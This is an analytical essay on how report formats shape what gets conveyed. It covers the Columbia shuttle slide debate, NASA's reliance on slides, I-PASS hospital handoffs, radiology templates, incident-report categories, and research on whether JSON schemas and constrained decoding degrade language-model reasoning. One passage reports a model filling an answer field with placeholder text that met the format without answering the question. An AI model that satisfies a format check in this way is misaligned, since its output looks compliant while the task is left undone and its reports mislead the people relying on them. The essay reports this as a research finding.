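Tufte proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" for the slide. It is closer to the truth than Boeing's title, but "irrelevance" is too strong, because the tests did show how small pieces of foam behave and the analysts had little else to extrapolate from. Tufte's title also doesn't tell a manager what to do.

David Glover, an advertising writer, posted a better rewrite in the online discussion under Tufte's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003). Glover's three bullets were that the tests used small pieces of foam, that the piece that struck Columbia was much larger, and that we don't know how much damage this could cause. On a second slide, he recommended using any available means to find out, such as spy satellites or a spacewalk. (Glover put the foam at 10 to 20 times the size of the test pieces, which is far too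 low by volume.) He knew how the flight had ended, which makes such a slide much easier to write. Still, his slide is a bullet list, so bullets did not prevent Boeing from stating the caveat plainly.

Tufte argues that slides hold so little that presenters abbreviate until their statements become vague or false. He also argues that outlines break reasoning into fragments, which the audience sees one after another when it needs to compare them side by side. He found a median of 40 words on 1,460 text slides from the internet, about eight seconds of silent reading. The Boeing slides had a median of 97. That is far fewer than on a printed page but more than twice the usual number, and Glover's three bullets would have fitted easily, so a shortage of space can't be the whole explanation.

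Tufte would largely replace slides with paper for serious work. An 11-by-17-inch sheet folded into four pages can hold up to 60,000 characters, which he equates with 50 to 250 typical slides. The audience can read it in any order and keep it. For technical findings, he wants a proper report written in sentences. In 2005, William A. Wood, a contributor to Tufte's forum thread *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, suggested a way to write one. The title states the message, and a paragraph justifying it becomes the abstract. The writer then circles each phrase in the abstract that needs explaining and writes the body by giving each a paragraph or two. Details that need more explanation go into an appendix.

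Under that procedure, an engineer who wrote "Crater is conservative" in the abstract would probably have circled "conservative" and had to explain it. The explanation would have been a natural place to admit that the evidence came from pieces of 3 cubic inches or less. But the writer still chooses the title, and an engineer who believed Crater was conservative could have said so there, as Boeing's did.

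Tufte's evidence that slides are inherently worse consists mostly of comparisons of how much information they hold, plus a few case studies. He argues that unless the tool is defective, nearly all PowerPoint users must be stupid while nearly all users of other methods are not. But people may use slides for quick pitches and reports for careful work, in which case slides would contain less even if the software were harmless. When a reader asked for an independent scientific comparison, Tufte replied that the world was already running an uncontrolled, non-randomised test on unwilling patients. He also called the Board's experience with NASA's slides "a fairly clean test", but it was not much of a test, because nobody gave the same findings to similar managers in prose. A useful experiment would give one group of managers Boeing's slide and another a paragraph with the same facts, then count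 how many in each group asked for pictures of the wing.

The flight offers weak evidence about prose. Tufte reports that about 90% of several hundred e-mails among lower-level NASA engineers used ordinary paragraphs, so the engineers could reason about the strike without nested bullets. But prose did not always preserve the caveat. On 26 January Rocha, who had pressed hard for pictures, e-mailed the result of the last damage case to McCormack and others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* reprints the e-mail. Rocha wrote in full paragraphs, named Crater as one of the tools and concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue. He did not mention the size of the test pieces. McCormack had heard about it two days earlier, which may be why Rocha left it out, but anyone who received only the e-mail would not have learned of it.

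### Slides in place of reports

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself criticised slides in a one-page sidebar, "Engineering by Viewgraphs". (A viewgraph is a page for an overhead projector, and NASA kept the word for computer slides.) The Board warned that information is inevitably lost when engineers condense an analysis to fit a standard form or slide, and that the placement and wording of information can misrepresent its priority. It thought a senior manager might read the Boeing slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life.

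Most of the detailed criticism in the sidebar comes from Tufte, so it hardly counts as a second opinion on the slide. The Board adds from its own experience that NASA officials repeatedly gave it slides instead of technical reports. It considered this habit an illustration of NASA's poor technical communication.

After the accident, NASA engineers still often used slides in place of formal reports. The Return to Flight Task Group assessed how the agency carried out the Board's recommendations. In an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) complain that engineers often recorded decisions and the reasons for them only in slides or e-mails. Many engineering packages reached formal control boards only as PowerPoint files. Some requirements appeared in a presentation, gained approval through a cover letter and never made it into a formal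 document. When members of the group asked for data, they often got slides without the supporting engineering. They thought many young engineers did not know how to write a formal report.

In the "Individual Member Observations" of Return to Flight Task Group (2005), seven members write that presentations should never replace formal documentation, or even supplement it. They say explicitly that these observations are not conclusions, but they had spent about two years dealing with NASA's paperwork.

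This complaint differs from Tufte's objection to the layout and is harder to answer. Even a well-designed slide needs someone there to explain it. After the briefing on 24 January, a specialist who doubted the "conservatism" had no written argument to check.

### Norman's objection

Norman thinks the slide's design did not affect the engineers' conclusion. In his account, they had finished their analysis and decided that serious damage was unlikely before they made the slides. They gave prominence to what they thought important, and put the size of the foam in small type because they had considered it and judged that it did not change the answer. On this view, a better layout would only have presented the wrong answer more clearly. Norman would still have put less on the slide, because listeners cannot study a dense page while somebody talks.

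This is a strong argument, because a summary has to rank things. If engineers gave every dismissed worry the same prominence as their conclusion, managers could not find the conclusion. Norman even counts the last line in the engineers' favour, since people trying to mislead would have left it out. He also warns that hindsight draws today's readers straight to the 1,920 figure, because they know the shuttle was lost. On 24 January the managers' advisers had many possible worries to consider, including the landing-gear door, the angle of impact and the effect of several missing tiles.

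Other specialists partly agreed with him. In interviews collected by Atkinson, in *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*, the educational psychologist Richard Mayer called PowerPoint a medium that people can use well or badly, as they can a book. Bob Horn, who studies visual communication, defended hierarchy as one of the main ways to manage complexity, though he thought that this particular slide used it confusingly. (Norman discloses that Microsoft, which makes PowerPoint, was one of his clients, but not its PowerPoint team.)

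The summary slide at the end of the deck supports Norman. It says only that the review of test data "shows wide variation in impact response", and omits both the 640-fold gap and the statement that the flight was outside the test data. Changing the bullets or fonts would not have restored a caveat that the analysts had left off their own summary. The Board also concluded that using Crater on such a large piece made its predictions less accurate in ways that the engineers did not fully understand.

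But Norman goes too far when he infers that the engineers thought the point unimportant, since they stressed it aloud at the briefing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account of this presumably relies on interviews after the accident, when the engineers had strong reason to remember their doubts, but engineers had also raised doubts during the flight. Rocha wrote on 22 January that without better pictures the analyses would "retain significant uncertainties". When Calvin Schomburg, the managers' trusted tile expert, challenged the team's Boeing analysts, they argued for pictures too, telling him that something the size of a large cooler had hit the shuttle at 500 miles per hour and that with pictures they would at least know what had happened if things went terribly wrong.

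The engineers seem to have believed that Columbia would probably land safely, but also that their analysis might well be wrong. They put the conclusion in the slide's title and the doubt at the bottom, and then stressed the doubt aloud. Norman is right that the slide followed their conclusion, but it conveyed much less doubt than they felt.

### What McCormack passed on

McCormack spoke at the top managers' meeting without the charts, so the layout cannot have misled Linda Ham and her colleagues there. Boeing's reports also circulated by e-mail, but if the slides influenced the meeting, they probably did so through McCormack.

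There are signs that they did. The wording on the deck's second and last slides is close to what he told the managers:

| In the deck | McCormack to the managers |
|---|---|
| Crater is the "official evaluation tool" (second slide) | Crater is the engineers' "official evaluation tool" |
| Potential for large damage to the heat protection (summary) | Potential for significant tile damage |
| One missing tile could cause local structural damage but no burn-through (summary) | Local heating damage possible, no burn-through |
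| Damage to the leading-edge panels limited to their coating (summary) | Possible coating damage, no issue |
| Analysis of several missing tiles continues (summary) | One case still to run |
| Possible effect on turnaround, safe return (summary) | Possible turnaround repairs, no safety-of-flight issue yet |
| The flight is significantly outside the test data (sixth slide only) | Not mentioned |

The engineers probably used the same phrases aloud, so this does not prove that McCormack worked from the slides. But he also heard them stress the limits of Crater, and this warning did not reach the managers. In a passage that Tufte quotes, the Board concludes that McCormack thought the Boeing analysis was rigorous and quantitative, although the team had reported it as incomplete and uncertain. The Board thought the headings and bullets on the key chart highlighted what management already believed.

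When NASA released the charts, it said in a statement quoted by Harwood that they were not a comprehensive record because the analysis had included "extensive verbal communication". NASA was defending itself, but the Board's account supports the claim. Unfortunately, the engineers' emphasis on their doubts was part of that verbal communication, so McCormack had to remember it for an hour and then fit it into three minutes.

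The slide also came too late to cause the refusal of pictures, since NASA had cancelled the request on 22 January, the day before the date on the deck. But it might have influenced how NASA handled a later offer from the Defense Department to take pictures. On 29 January William Readdy, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, said that NASA would accept the offer, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had concluded that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue. The military never took any pictures. If the managers had understood on 24 January how weak the analysis was, Readdy would have had less reason to give the offer low priority.

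### What the slide can be blamed for

The famous slide was about tiles, but the foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge. Boeing's eighth slide dealt with those panels and is much easier to read, with a small table of the predicted depth of damage at five angles. At 20 degrees the predicted depth is about 0.28 inches, enough to go through a panel nominally 0.233 inches thick. Below the table, the analysts still dismissed the danger at 21 degrees, the maximum reported angle. The slide's title mentioned that the prediction was based on ice, but the plain statement that nobody had data on foam hitting these panels was in a sub-bullet on the second slide. In the summary, the analysts limited the predicted damage to the coating.

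No layout could have supplied the missing test, but a written report might have made its absence easier for an outsider to spot. The same is true of the tile analysis.

The layout was at fault only in letting the analysts put a reassuring title and the fact that undermined it on one slide without saying how the two were related. Most of the people who saw that slide in the briefing also heard the engineers explain the problem, so the layout probably did less damage there than Tufte suggests.

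The summary slide may have mattered more, because McCormack's talk resembles it. The analysts could have added a line there saying that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests, and that the analysis therefore could not rule out a burn-through. McCormack might still have dropped the line, and Ham might still have called the strike a turnaround issue, but McCormack would have had to leave out part of the engineers' written conclusion.

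## When fixed forms help people report, and when they hide findings

Medicine offers better evidence than the Columbia accident about how report formats work in general. Researchers have compared fixed and free formats for two routine tasks, handing over patients at shift changes and describing radiology scans. Their results conflict, partly because a "structured" report can mean anything from a list of headings to a menu of ready-made sentences.

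### The I-PASS handoff

In a hospital, a handoff is the conversation or document with which one doctor passes responsibility for a patient to the next. The best-studied format for it is I-PASS, which has five parts in a fixed order:

- Illness severity
- Patient summary
- Action list
- Situation awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong, and what to do if it does)
- Synthesis by receiver (the incoming doctor repeats the main points and can ask questions)

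In the main study of I-PASS, doctors handed over about eleven patients in a session. Severity probably comes first so that the receiver hears at once which patients are very ill and knows when to listen most carefully. Boeing's slide, by contrast, put the most worrying fact at the bottom.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the format, and then counted errors again during the same six months of the year as the first count. At each hospital, a research nurse reviewed the medical records five days a week. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

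| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable injuries from care per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per patient for a spoken handoff | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. The small changes in the last two rows could easily be chance. The third row is a useful check because a better handoff should not affect injuries that nobody could have prevented.

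The study still had no control group, and the nurses knew which period they were in. Error rates did not change significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all of them. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero. That is a suspiciously good result for a handoff format, and the nurses may have changed how they counted errors.

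The hospitals also changed much more than the form. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and had a computer module to work through. Senior doctors learned to watch handoffs and give feedback, and a campaign with its own logo and posters promoted the format. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which elements mattered most, and no one can tell from their results whether putting severity first made a difference.

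Looking at which parts improved tells us more about the form itself. In written handoffs, severity and contingency plans appeared significantly more often at all nine hospitals, but the patient summary improved at only six and the action list at five. Shahian's 2021 editorial, *I-PASS handover system*, notes that doctors without a set format often cover the first three parts anyway, but have not usually covered contingency plans or had the receiver repeat the message. Severity may also be among the neglected parts. In *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital, doctors stated it in only 8 of 37 handoffs before they adopted I-PASS. The form seems to have helped most consistently with what doctors tended to leave out.

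The researchers also gave a handoff credit for contingency plans if it explained what to do in case of trouble or explicitly stated that no trouble was expected, but not if it left the space blank. In the backup schema, by contrast, an empty `notes` field could mean either that all was well or that the worker never looked.

### Better handoffs, uncertain benefits

Other hospitals have reproduced the improvement in handoffs. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022) covered 32 hospitals and many specialties. It reports that the share of spoken handoffs with all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and of written ones from 10% to 74%. Reported injuries connected with handoffs fell by 47%, according to AONL's *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022), but that figure depends on people choosing to report.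 *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found eight of nine handoff elements still better after 18 months, though readmissions and complications had not changed significantly.

Randomised trials have found less evidence that patients benefit. In one, discussed in Shahian's editorial, six Argentinian children's intensive care units switched to I-PASS at different, randomly chosen times. Staff followed the format, but the rate of preventable injuries was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both before and after. The margin of error ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. In another trial, in eight American intensive care units, clinicians felt that a poor handoff had left them badly prepared in 7.2% of cases with the structured format, compared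 with 10.2% without it. Patients did not leave intensive care or come off ventilators any sooner.

Shahian still calls the evidence for I-PASS "overwhelming". He argues that intensive care units are already unusually careful, and that staff who know a trial is coming may improve their handoffs early. Both explanations are reasonable, but they would excuse almost any disappointing result. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and injuries as only moderate, and notes that nearly all the favourable evidence on patients comes from the format's developers.

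One German trial in that review was designed to separate the effect of a form's content from the effect of the attention that any new form brings. Doctors in seven intensive care wards used a tablet checklist at each change of shift. In some periods they used a medical checklist covering the patient's situation, assessment and risks, and in others a checklist covering matters such as vaccination and insurance. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly, although patients had better organ-failure scores in their first 24 hours when doctors used the medical checklist. The trial was a pilot with 61 doctors, so it doesn't settle whether the content makes a difference.

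*Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies of attempts to improve handoffs, with and without set formats. Injuries fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors in three of seven. Programmes that combined a change of form or procedure with training succeeded more often, but a form may help even without much training. In a 1996 randomised trial listed in the review, 5.8% of handoffs were poor when doctors used a standard handoff card, against 14.9% without it.

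What doctors pass on is better evidence of whether a format buries anomalies than how patients fare, because many other things affect a patient's recovery. The formats do well on that measure, but most of these studies checked only for the items that the form requested. A doctor who stopped mentioning that a patient's story didn't add up, because I-PASS has no line for it, would still get full marks.

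Some evidence suggests that fixed forms can lead people to leave things out. *Patient Handoff Protocols* (ICU Management & Practice, 2016) describes how the psychologist Joseph Keebler and colleagues analyzed 36 studies of handoff formats. Overall the formats helped, but the researchers also found 34 negative effects, 12 of which were missing information. They warn that staff given a protocol sometimes pass on only what it lists. They also suspect that studies without positive results often go unpublished, so the benefits are probably smaller than they look.

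### Templates and dictation in radiology

Radiologists traditionally dictate their reports as free prose. *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (Johnson, Chen and colleagues, 2009) tested software meant to replace dictation. Users picked standard terms from pull-down menus, which were in effect closed lists, and the software turned the chosen terms into complete sentences (AuntMinnie, *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*).

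The 34 trainee radiologists in the study first dictated reports on the same 25 brain scans of patients with suspected strokes. Four months later they read the scans again. A control group of 16 dictated as before, and the other 18 used the software. The scores are out of 100:

| Group and measure | First round (all dictated) | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation group, accuracy | 91.4 | 92.4 |
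| Software group, accuracy | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Dictation group, completeness | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Software group, completeness | 68.7 | 54.3 |

Compared with the control group, the software users lost about 4 points of accuracy and 18 of completeness. They made some more mistakes, but mainly they left things out. Their most common complaints were that the software limited what they could put in a report and that it took too long. Either problem could explain the omissions, since a trainee who is tired of clicking may stop early. The grading also has a weakness, because Johnson personally marked the reports and could presumably recognise the software's stock sentences.

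A more recent study, *The influence of structured reporting* (2026), found the reverse. Across ten head and neck ultrasound cases, structured reports scored 72.4% for completeness and 77.3% for accuracy, while free-text reports scored 20.5% and 12.5%. The scoring probably gave no credit for details that a report omitted, in which case "accuracy" partly measured completeness, because it is hard to believe that seven-eighths of what people wrote freely was false. A template has a large advantage if graders look for the same items it lists.

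Incidental findings, such as a lump on an adrenal gland in a patient with suspected appendicitis, are a better test because they have nothing to do with the reason for the scan. *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* (2024) compared 43 structured reports on abdominal scans with 149 free-text ones. The structured reports covered most organs more often, including incidental findings, though some of the differences could have been due to chance. The odds of a comment were about eight times as high for the adrenal glands and about nine times as high for the bones and soft tissues.

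These figures suggest that a template can draw attention to places a hurried radiologist would skip. But a comment may only record that the spleen looks normal, so more comments may not mean more findings. The comparison was also not randomised. The hospital's own radiologists wrote 77% of the structured reports and 54% of the free ones, and an outside service wrote the rest, so some of the difference may be due to who wrote the reports.

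Much of the other evidence concerns whether people like structured reports, and they do. In a study reported by Health Imaging's *Radiology*, doctors rated them 8.25 for clarity, against 7.45 for conventional ones. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (2026), 89% of the radiologists on the expert panel judged a structured sample report more useful than a free-text one. However, a reader can't tell from a report alone what the radiologist saw and left out. NASA's managers might well have rated the Mission Evaluation Room's "bottom line" highly for clarity, too, without knowing what it left out.

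Templates may also bring rules about wording. When two sections of the radiology department in *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* adopted templates in 2016, the department also discouraged hedging and ambiguous words such as "prominent", because they made reports sound less certain. But if the radiologist is uncertain, a report that sounds uncertain is correct, and deleting the hedge removes a caveat. Vague words do cause problems, as the five uses of "significant" on Boeing's slide show, but a better remedy is to state what is uncertain and why.

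### What the boxes lose and the narrative keeps

Hospital staff in England and Wales used to report safety incidents to a national database that combined fixed categories with a free-text account. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, Hope, Bowers and colleagues (2026) read the accounts in a random sample of incidents that staff had filed as "no harm". They kept 388 incidents that involved injectable drugs for dying patients outside hospital. In 107 of these (28%), staff had described harm in the account.

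In the worst case, a nurse gave a patient 15 mg of an antipsychotic instead of 1.5 mg and realised the mistake about four hours later. A colleague then phoned to say that the patient had died. The report was still filed as "no harm", but the researchers reclassified it as a death that the error had hastened.

The categories were partly at fault, because the database's definitions of harm did not explicitly include psychological harm, which 43 of the 107 accounts described. That omission can't explain the other 64, in which staff described some other harm that was still recorded as "no harm". The researchers also used a broad standard, under which a relative's passing distress counted as mild harm, and they rated 94 of the cases as mild. A narrower standard would have given a lower figure, but it would still have included the death.

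Health services have too many reports to study them all and tend to concentrate on harmful incidents, so a "no harm" label makes it less likely that anyone will read the account itself. The In-Flight Anomaly label had a similar effect on NASA's records of foam strikes. Hope and colleagues recovered the information only because the form included a narrative and they had time to read it. They also found that late medication was involved in 26% of the harmful cases and 8% of the others, a pattern the label had hidden.

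Organisations like categories because narratives take work to read. *The Risks and Outcomes Resulting From Medication Errors*, a study of 9,269 Finnish incident reports, notes that categories convert easily into numbers, whereas somebody has to analyse narratives first. In those reports, a supervisor assessed the outcome for the patient, so the outcome label could be one person's summary of another person's account, much like the summaries that moved up NASA's hierarchy.

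Staff also leave some things out of the narrative. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) analysed 400 incident reports from one British maternity service and interviewed 14 of its clinicians. They conclude that mandatory fields, drop-down menus and preset categories appear to shape what staff record. Staff under-reported near misses and colleagues' conduct, and problems with hierarchy or language came up less consistently. But the clinicians also described a lack of feedback and fear of the consequences, and redesigning the form won't make a junior midwife comfortable reporting a consultant.

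An open text box doesn't guarantee a full account either. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (2026) cites earlier findings that incident reports often omit causes and follow-up actions. The World Health Organization's minimum model for such reports has fixed questions about what happened, why, and what staff did about it, but writers can answer them however they like.

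### Prompting and excluding

A form can prompt writers to report something they would probably have left out. It can also exclude something they noticed, if it has no place for the observation or no permitted answer that fits. For example, a template with a line for the adrenal glands prompts a radiologist to look at them, but if the only choices are "normal" and "enlarged", the radiologist can't record that a gland of normal size has an odd texture.

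This distinction explains some of the conflict in the evidence. I-PASS fixes the questions but leaves the answers open, and it reliably gets information that people often leave out into handoffs. Johnson's software also restricted the answers, and its users left out more. But the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. A fairer test would give radiologists the same headings with either menus or free text underneath.

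There is also much better evidence on what forms prompt people to report than on what forms exclude. Researchers usually score reports against a list they drew up in advance, and a finding nobody foresaw is unlikely to be on their list or on the form. Two studies looked beyond the form's own questions, and both found losses. Johnson and colleagues graded reports against an expert consensus on each scan and the confirmed diagnosis, and Hope and colleagues compared the boxes with the narratives.

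A fixed question can still bring out an answer that the form's designer didn't foresee. I-PASS prompts clinicians to say what might go wrong with a patient, and its designers did not have to know the answer for any particular child. In the backup example, a line for the number of rows would have made the technician count them, but the designer would have had to think of rows first. A line for anything unexpected covers far more cases but, like the remarks box, helps only if the technician has counted the rows.

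## Whether writing to a schema makes a model reason worse

People who fill in a form have usually made their observations already, but a language model does part of its thinking in the text it writes. A schema that restricts the text may therefore also restrict the thinking. In the backup example, a worker could have both row counts in its context and never compare them.

Several research teams have tested whether models answer less accurately when they must use a fixed format. Lee and colleagues call the loss a "format tax" and define it as the score with free text minus the score with the format. Estimates range from a modest gain to a loss of more than 50 percentage points, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in models, schemas and prompts.

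### How a schema could interfere

Field order matters when a model writes a report, even though it may not matter to the program that reads it, because the model cannot go back and change an earlier field. If the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model has to answer before it has written any reasoning, and what it writes afterwards can only justify or contradict that answer.

Formatting may also interfere with reasoning. A model that solves a problem inside JSON also has to close brackets, escape quotation marks and keep track of the remaining fields. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) suggests that this extra work does no harm when the model has ability to spare, but crowds out reasoning when the task is near the model's limit.

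Constrained decoding could itself make a model reason worse. If the schema calls for a number where the model would have started a calculation, the model has to write a number instead.

### The 2024 result and the objections to it

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the debate with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models on reasoning tasks. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text, 75% when the prompt simply asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified a schema. Llama 3 8B scored 75%, 65% and 49% under the same three conditions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89% throughout.

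Another task was to join the last letters of several words. In a mode meant to guarantee valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason" in every response, so it answered before working through the letters.

Some of the losses in the study may have had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems fell from 87% to 23% when it had to follow a schema, but about 60% of its JSON answers to those problems contained parsing errors. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diseases, strict JSON often did as well as free text or better. Tam and colleagues suspect that limiting the possible answers prevented mistakes, an advantage of a closed list as long as it includes the right answer.

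Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the free-text and JSON prompts did not match. One JSON prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the letter task with constrained decoding and 73% without it. On the mathematics, it scored 78% with constrained decoding and 77% without it. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but no model could have worked out the expected format from that JSON prompt.

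In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues also criticise earlier comparisons for weak controls. According to Fan, the team found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Which models lose accuracy

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON and three other formats. On the first three tasks, all six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost roughly 1 to 9 points of accuracy on average. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain.

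Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format. The older GPT-5 nano scored about 5 points lower. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the newer models avoid this drop because of special training or because they are generally more capable.

The format sometimes helped a model reason. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-text answers to the logic puzzles, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Like the contingency line in I-PASS, the field prompted for something the writer tended to skip. More often, the format made models write less. Across all tasks with set answers, 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most.

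Fan tried a much heavier schema. The JSON prompt ran to 1,774 characters and demanded fields for the known values, the approach and every step of the solution, with a check on each. A long list of demands might confuse a model even without JSON, so Fan also wrote a detailed prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. These are the scores on 100 hard competition problems:

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
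|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's drop came from the 2,048-token limit on answers, which 49% of its JSON answers hit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its free-text score. GPT-4o mini never hit the original limit and gained just 2 points from the higher one, so its loss must have another cause.

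Lee and colleagues had found no loss in the same Haiku model, but their schemas were simpler than Fan's heavy one, with little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. When Fan used a similarly light schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free text in the same set of runs. GPT-4o mini scored 58% with the light schema, 47% with a medium one and 36% with the heavy one. A developer who keeps adding required fields to catch every anomaly may make a weak model less likely to correctly interpret what it finds.

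Sonnet may be less immune to schemas than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was running the model. That is possible, but because scores fell only with the heaviest schema, the drop looks a lot like a format effect in the updated service.

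The strongest model in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved ten of the problems only in free text and three only in JSON, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. It also scored 4 points lower in JSON on graduate-level science questions, which could also be chance. Pooling the two tests makes the loss statistically significant, but Fan describes that analysis as exploratory and after the fact. When Opus could think at length before answering the competition problems in JSON, its score rose to 94.7%.

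### Whether constrained decoding is to blame

In the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues found that asking for the format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by only another 1.6. The drop was much larger for GPT-5.4 nano, whose mathematics score fell by 59 points when software forced it to follow an XML format. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfied the format without answering the question.

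Nguyen, Silva and colleagues defended the technique more strongly in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026). They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same, and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. Some of the gains reflect strict marking of the format. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics in JSON rose from 0% without the constraint to 87% with it, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because almost none of the unconstrained answers had exactly the required form.

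Other gains were larger. In one letter task, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". A rule requiring four letters changed the answer to "oyaa". Rules of this kind added as much as 17.4 points, but the designer has to know in advance what a right answer looks like.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that the constraint cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. In simplified notation:

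P_constrained(true answer) = P(true answer) ÷ Z

Z is the product of the shares of probability that the permitted tokens held at each step of writing the true answer. Z is never more than 1, so dividing the true answer's probability by Z cannot make that answer less likely. In the invented example of the backup report, Z is 0.4, so if the true answer is `unknown`, its probability rises from 6% to 15%.

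The proof assumes that the schema permits the true answer, so it would not apply if that answer were `partial`. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the assumption usually holds when the answer field accepts any text. The assumption is much less safe with a closed list, because an anomaly is often something the designer did not foresee. The proof also assumes that the model has already finished reasoning. If the schema restricts the reasoning as well, accuracy may go up or down.

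One of their smaller experiments suggests that models make more mistakes when their natural answer is missing from the list. Four models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, but the software blocked those two words and made them choose from ten others, such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points in every model, even though a suitable word was always available. The prompt still asked for the blocked words, which may have made the drop larger. Nguyen and colleagues find it promising that the models did so well, but the errors are probably a concern for developers who write closed lists.

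Other results are less favourable to constrained decoding. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026), asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing the format lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by another 25.3 points and Qwen3 8B's by only 1.2. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often hurt instruction-trained models on text generation, though it often helped models without that training. The effect evidently depends on the model, so the advice in *Inference for Reasoning Models* to compare constrained and unconstrained accuracy on the model one intends to use is sensible.

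### Reasoning first, formatting second

The cheapest remedy is to change the order of the fields. The schema for the backup test lists `result` before `notes`, so a model that follows this order gives its verdict before it describes what it found:

```json
{"result": "pass", "notes": "91,000 rows restored. Yesterday's count was 100,000."}
```

If `notes` comes first, the model can compare the two counts before it chooses:

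```json
{"notes": "91,000 rows restored. Yesterday's count was 100,000, so 9% are missing. Cause not found.", "result": "unknown"}
```

A schema that leaves no room for reasoning can make a model much less accurate. On the hard competition problems, GPT-4o scored 17% with a schema that held only the answer and 59% with one that also had a reasoning field. Fan also forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answers through a tool call, and in practice it wrote no reasoning beforehand. It scored 10% this way, compared with 60% in free text.

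Even an elaborate schema can preserve a model's accuracy if it leaves enough room for reasoning. In the logic system described in *Prove What You Can* (2026), each goal, derivation and verdict begins with a free-text reasoning field. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one set of problems and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

A more thorough remedy is to let the model answer in free text and then ask it to convert the answer into the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this preserved nearly all the free-text accuracy in most models. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, it significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it wrote the structured answer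 improved results in 43 comparisons but worsened them in 11.

Fan put thinking and formatting into one prompt, in that order. This recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. For Haiku, raising the token limit worked about as well, so the order may not have been the main reason for the recovery.

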